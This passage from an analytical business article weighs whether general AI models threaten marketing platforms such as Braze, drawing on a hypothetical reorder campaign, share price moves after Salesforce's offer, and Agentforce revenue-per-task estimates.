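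**Measuring.** A model can design a test and analyse the results, but another system has to assign customers to groups at random and record what they buy. Decisioning Studio Go requires a control group, whose members get random combinations of the options the agent can choose from. Suppose 4.5% of the 40,000 customers in this group reorder, compared with 5% of the 360,000 customers for whom the agent chooses. Those 360,000 customers would place 18,000 orders, 1,800 more than the 16,200 expected from random choices.

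Random choice is a weak baseline, though. An experienced marketer would not send a dog food offer at three in the morning, so the agent could outperform the control group without outperforming the marketer. The test also can't show how many people would have reordered without any message.

| Task | What a general model can do alone | What it needs from other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the audience | Suggest a rule and write the query | Current orders and consent records |
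| Writing | Nearly everything | The brand's guidelines |
| Timing | Make a sensible estimate | Each customer's past responses |
| Sending | Nothing | Delivery services, opt-outs and limits |
| Measuring | Design the test and analyse it | Random groups and later purchases |

The optimists are right that a model needs help with most of the campaign, but their claim that Braze owns what the model needs is weaker. The pet food company collected the orders and consents itself, and Braze stores copies. Most of Braze's large customers also copy their campaign results into their own systems, so even the records of what worked are often available elsewhere.

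So the company could build its own platform, but the main obstacle is the cost of running it. The average Braze customer pays roughly $330,000 a year. Two experienced American engineers can easily cost more than that, so a company that needed two to maintain its own system would save nothing. If AI agents did most of the maintenance and it needed only half of one engineer's time, it might save $200,000 a year. The biggest brands pay Braze far more and could save more, but they would also lose more if their own system failed during the December shopping season.

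AI also makes it easier to switch marketing platforms, because agents can speed up rebuilding and testing customer journeys. That should help Braze win more customers from older products, but it should also help competitors win customers from Braze.

### What AI companies and platforms have done so far

In February 2026 Google partnered with Klaviyo, a marketing platform, to combine Google's search, advertising, AI and messaging with Klaviyo's live customer data (Mitkov, 2026, *Klaviyo Stock Jumps After Google Partnership Announcement*). Google already has excellent models and enormous amounts of consumer data, yet it still saw some use in Klaviyo's. This is moderately good evidence for the optimists, although Google could later compete with Klaviyo.

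Klaviyo evidently doesn't think data will be enough. In August, Klaviyo (2026) agreed to acquire the team and technology of Agency, an AI company, and to put Agency's chief executive, Elias Torres, in charge of Klaviyo's agents. Braze made a similar choice when it bought OfferFit. Both companies seem to believe that another company will supply the agent if they don't.

A specialist can also use its experience to train a better model for its own field. When Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, it wrote that Fin's customer support model, Apex, resolved more queries than the best general models available. The article Salesforce cited compared Apex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. Salesforce would need to repeat the comparison regularly to show that Fin has a lasting advantage.

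### What the share prices show

Klaviyo's and HubSpot's shares rose noticeably in early trading on 20 October, 李 reports. MarketWatch put Klaviyo's rise at 11%, but the size of HubSpot's is less clear. Niraj Patel and Maria Beltran, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, pointed out that these companies face a direct threat from OpenAI and Anthropic. 李 adds that Salesforce's willingness to pay a 58% premium made investors reconsider how well older marketing software companies can defend themselves against AI and what they are worth.

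One reading is that investors became less afraid of AI. Salesforce knows the business well, and it had just offered 6.2 times Braze's annual revenue when the market valued the company at 3.8 times. Salesforce would have been unlikely to offer that much if it thought AI would soon make Braze obsolete.

But the shares could have risen even if nobody had changed their mind about AI, because investors may have thought that Klaviyo or HubSpot would be the next to receive an offer. A simple formula gives the size of this effect:

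rise in share price = rise in the chance of a takeover × expected premium

If investors expected a buyer to pay the same 58% premium for Klaviyo, takeover hopes alone would explain its 11% rise only if the chance of a takeover had gone up by 19 percentage points (0.11 ÷ 0.58). With an expected premium of 40%, the increase would have to be about 28 points. That is a lot for one morning, so takeover hopes probably explain only part of the rise. Klaviyo might also pick up unhappy Braze customers, which would be another reason for the rise unrelated to AI.

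Takeover hopes can strongly affect marketing software shares. HubSpot's shares fell about 12% in one day in July 2024, after a report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had dropped its interest in buying the company.

Software shares also rose twice in August 2026, for different reported reasons. On 3 August, Barchart's *Salesforce, HubSpot, Okta, Workday, and Datadog Shares Skyrocket* (2026) credited easing tension with Iran and a wave of "AI-driven M&A". On 27 August, shares in Braze and several other software companies rose without any takeover. StockStory's *Braze, Procore Technologies, PTC, Samsara, and Zeta Global Stocks Trade Up* (2026) attributed this to strong results, including Salesforce's, which had eased fears that AI would disrupt the industry. Such explanations are often guesses made within hours, but these two make it plausible that both takeovers and easing fears about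 AI had an effect in October.

Salesforce would benefit from the cost savings and from no longer losing customers to Braze even in a shrinking market, so the premium isn't a clean measure of its view of AI either.

Klaviyo's share price over the next year should be more informative than its gain on the first morning. If no one bids for the company and the shares still keep that gain relative to other software companies, takeover hopes were probably not the main cause.

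### How much AI Salesforce is selling

Salesforce's published figures on its AI products cover the whole company, not marketing alone. Its AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter to October 2026, compared with a restated 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Salesforce had earlier put annual recurring revenue from Agentforce and Data 360 at about $3.9 billion, up more than 210% from the year before. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if they all continued.

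*Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) gives the earlier period as the previous quarter, which would mean that the number of tasks rose 80% in three months. That is very fast growth, but a task may be anything from summarising an email to settling a refund dispute. The total doesn't show how many tasks the AI did well, how many related to marketing, or whether customers paid extra for them.

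Payment matters most for the dispute over AI, because pessimists can accept that people will use AI heavily and still expect its price to collapse. Until December, outsiders could roughly estimate Agentforce's revenue per task. Faisal puts its annual recurring revenue at about $1.5 billion in the quarter to July, or $375 million for three months. Dividing that by 4 billion tasks gives about 9 cents each. In December, Salesforce published the new task count without a revenue figure for Agentforce, which it had given in each of the previous four quarters.

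| If Agentforce's recurring revenue | Revenue per task in the latest quarter |
|---|---|
| Stayed at $1.5 billion | 5.2 cents |
| Rose by a third, to $2 billion | 6.9 cents |
| Rose as fast as tasks, to $2.7 billion | 9.4 cents |

These amounts are approximate because some of the tasks come from AI features outside Agentforce. Salesforce's published figures are consistent with either the top row, which would support the pessimists, or the bottom row, which would support the optimists.

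Salesforce hasn't explained the change in detail. Faisal notes that the company increasingly bundles agents into the licences that customers already buy, which makes revenue from agents harder to separate. That explanation is reasonable, but companies also bundle products when customers won't pay for them separately. Faisal also reports that bookings of AI products grew 180% from a year earlier. This suggests strong demand, though the growth is hard to judge without a dollar amount.

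Salesforce has changed its measures before. A year earlier, it put 3.2 trillion tokens in the headline of its results (Salesforce, 2025). Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and nobody outside the company can convert them into tasks. The Agentforce name has also become harder to follow. According to *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names* (Dina, 2026), Salesforce removed "Agentforce" from the names of some of its top products in September 2026, and Sales Cloud got its old name back.

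If Agentforce accounted for about $1.5 billion of the $3.9 billion, Data 360 brought in the other $2.4 billion. In December 2025 the two products together had nearly $1.4 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025). Data 360 is unlikely to have grown that much by itself in less than a year. The most likely explanation is that Salesforce now counts some of the revenue it acquired with Informatica, which would mean it bought part of the growth.

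Excluding Informatica, Salesforce's total revenue grew about 9% in the latest quarter, based on Xinhua's figures. That was no faster than a year earlier, even though recurring revenue from AI and data products had nearly tripled. Either customers bought AI products instead of Salesforce's older ones, or growth in the older products slowed for other reasons. Total growth might have fallen without AI, but on the figures so far, AI has at best kept it steady.

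In August 2026 a report on Salesforce's customers concluded that Agentforce had not delivered meaningful growth two years after its launch, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*. Many customers doubted that their data was ready for agents. Their doubts are bad for Agentforce's sales, but they support the optimists' argument that good data is harder to get than a good model.

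The problem extends beyond Salesforce. Genpact, a consulting and technology company, surveyed 2,005 executives, and 79% said they had AI agents in use. Only 15% said they had fully connected their AI spending to specific effects on profit, Mills reports. Genpact sells help with closing this gap, so it has a reason to publicise it.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Renewal prices would be the most direct evidence. If optimists are right, Braze should hold its price per consumer reached while selling more AI tools, whereas pessimists expect customers to start demanding discounts by pointing out that they could build a replacement. Total revenue could hide falling prices for a while, because Braze might send many more messages. Its gross margin would be a better warning sign, especially if it fell in a year when phone networks had not raised their fees.

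It would also help to know where departing customers go. A retailer that leaves Braze for Adobe still thinks it needs a marketing platform, unlike one that switches to a system its own developers built with AI. Braze's sales staff presumably ask customers why they are leaving and what they will use instead, and even 50 honest answers would be more useful than another quarter's task counts.

New companies may show earliest whether AI makes marketing software more or less valuable. An established brand can stay with Braze for years just to avoid the trouble of moving, but a shop that opens in 2027 has no old automated message sequences to rebuild. If most new shops with a few hundred thousand customers still buy a marketing platform, the optimists' case will look strong. If they instead connect a general-purpose AI model to a database and a cheap message-delivery service, Braze's larger customers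 may eventually do the same.

The pet food company could also test the question directly by splitting its 400,000 lapsed customers at random into three groups. Braze's tools would run the campaign for one group, and a general model with its own database and delivery service would run it for another, with the same offers and budget. The third group would get nothing. After three months, the company would compare the profit from each group after software fees, AI charges and staff time. It should also count complaints and messages sent to people who had opted out, because legal penalties could wipe out any savings. One such test would settle little for a bank or an airline, but a dozen across different industries would show which parts of Braze's service are worth paying for.
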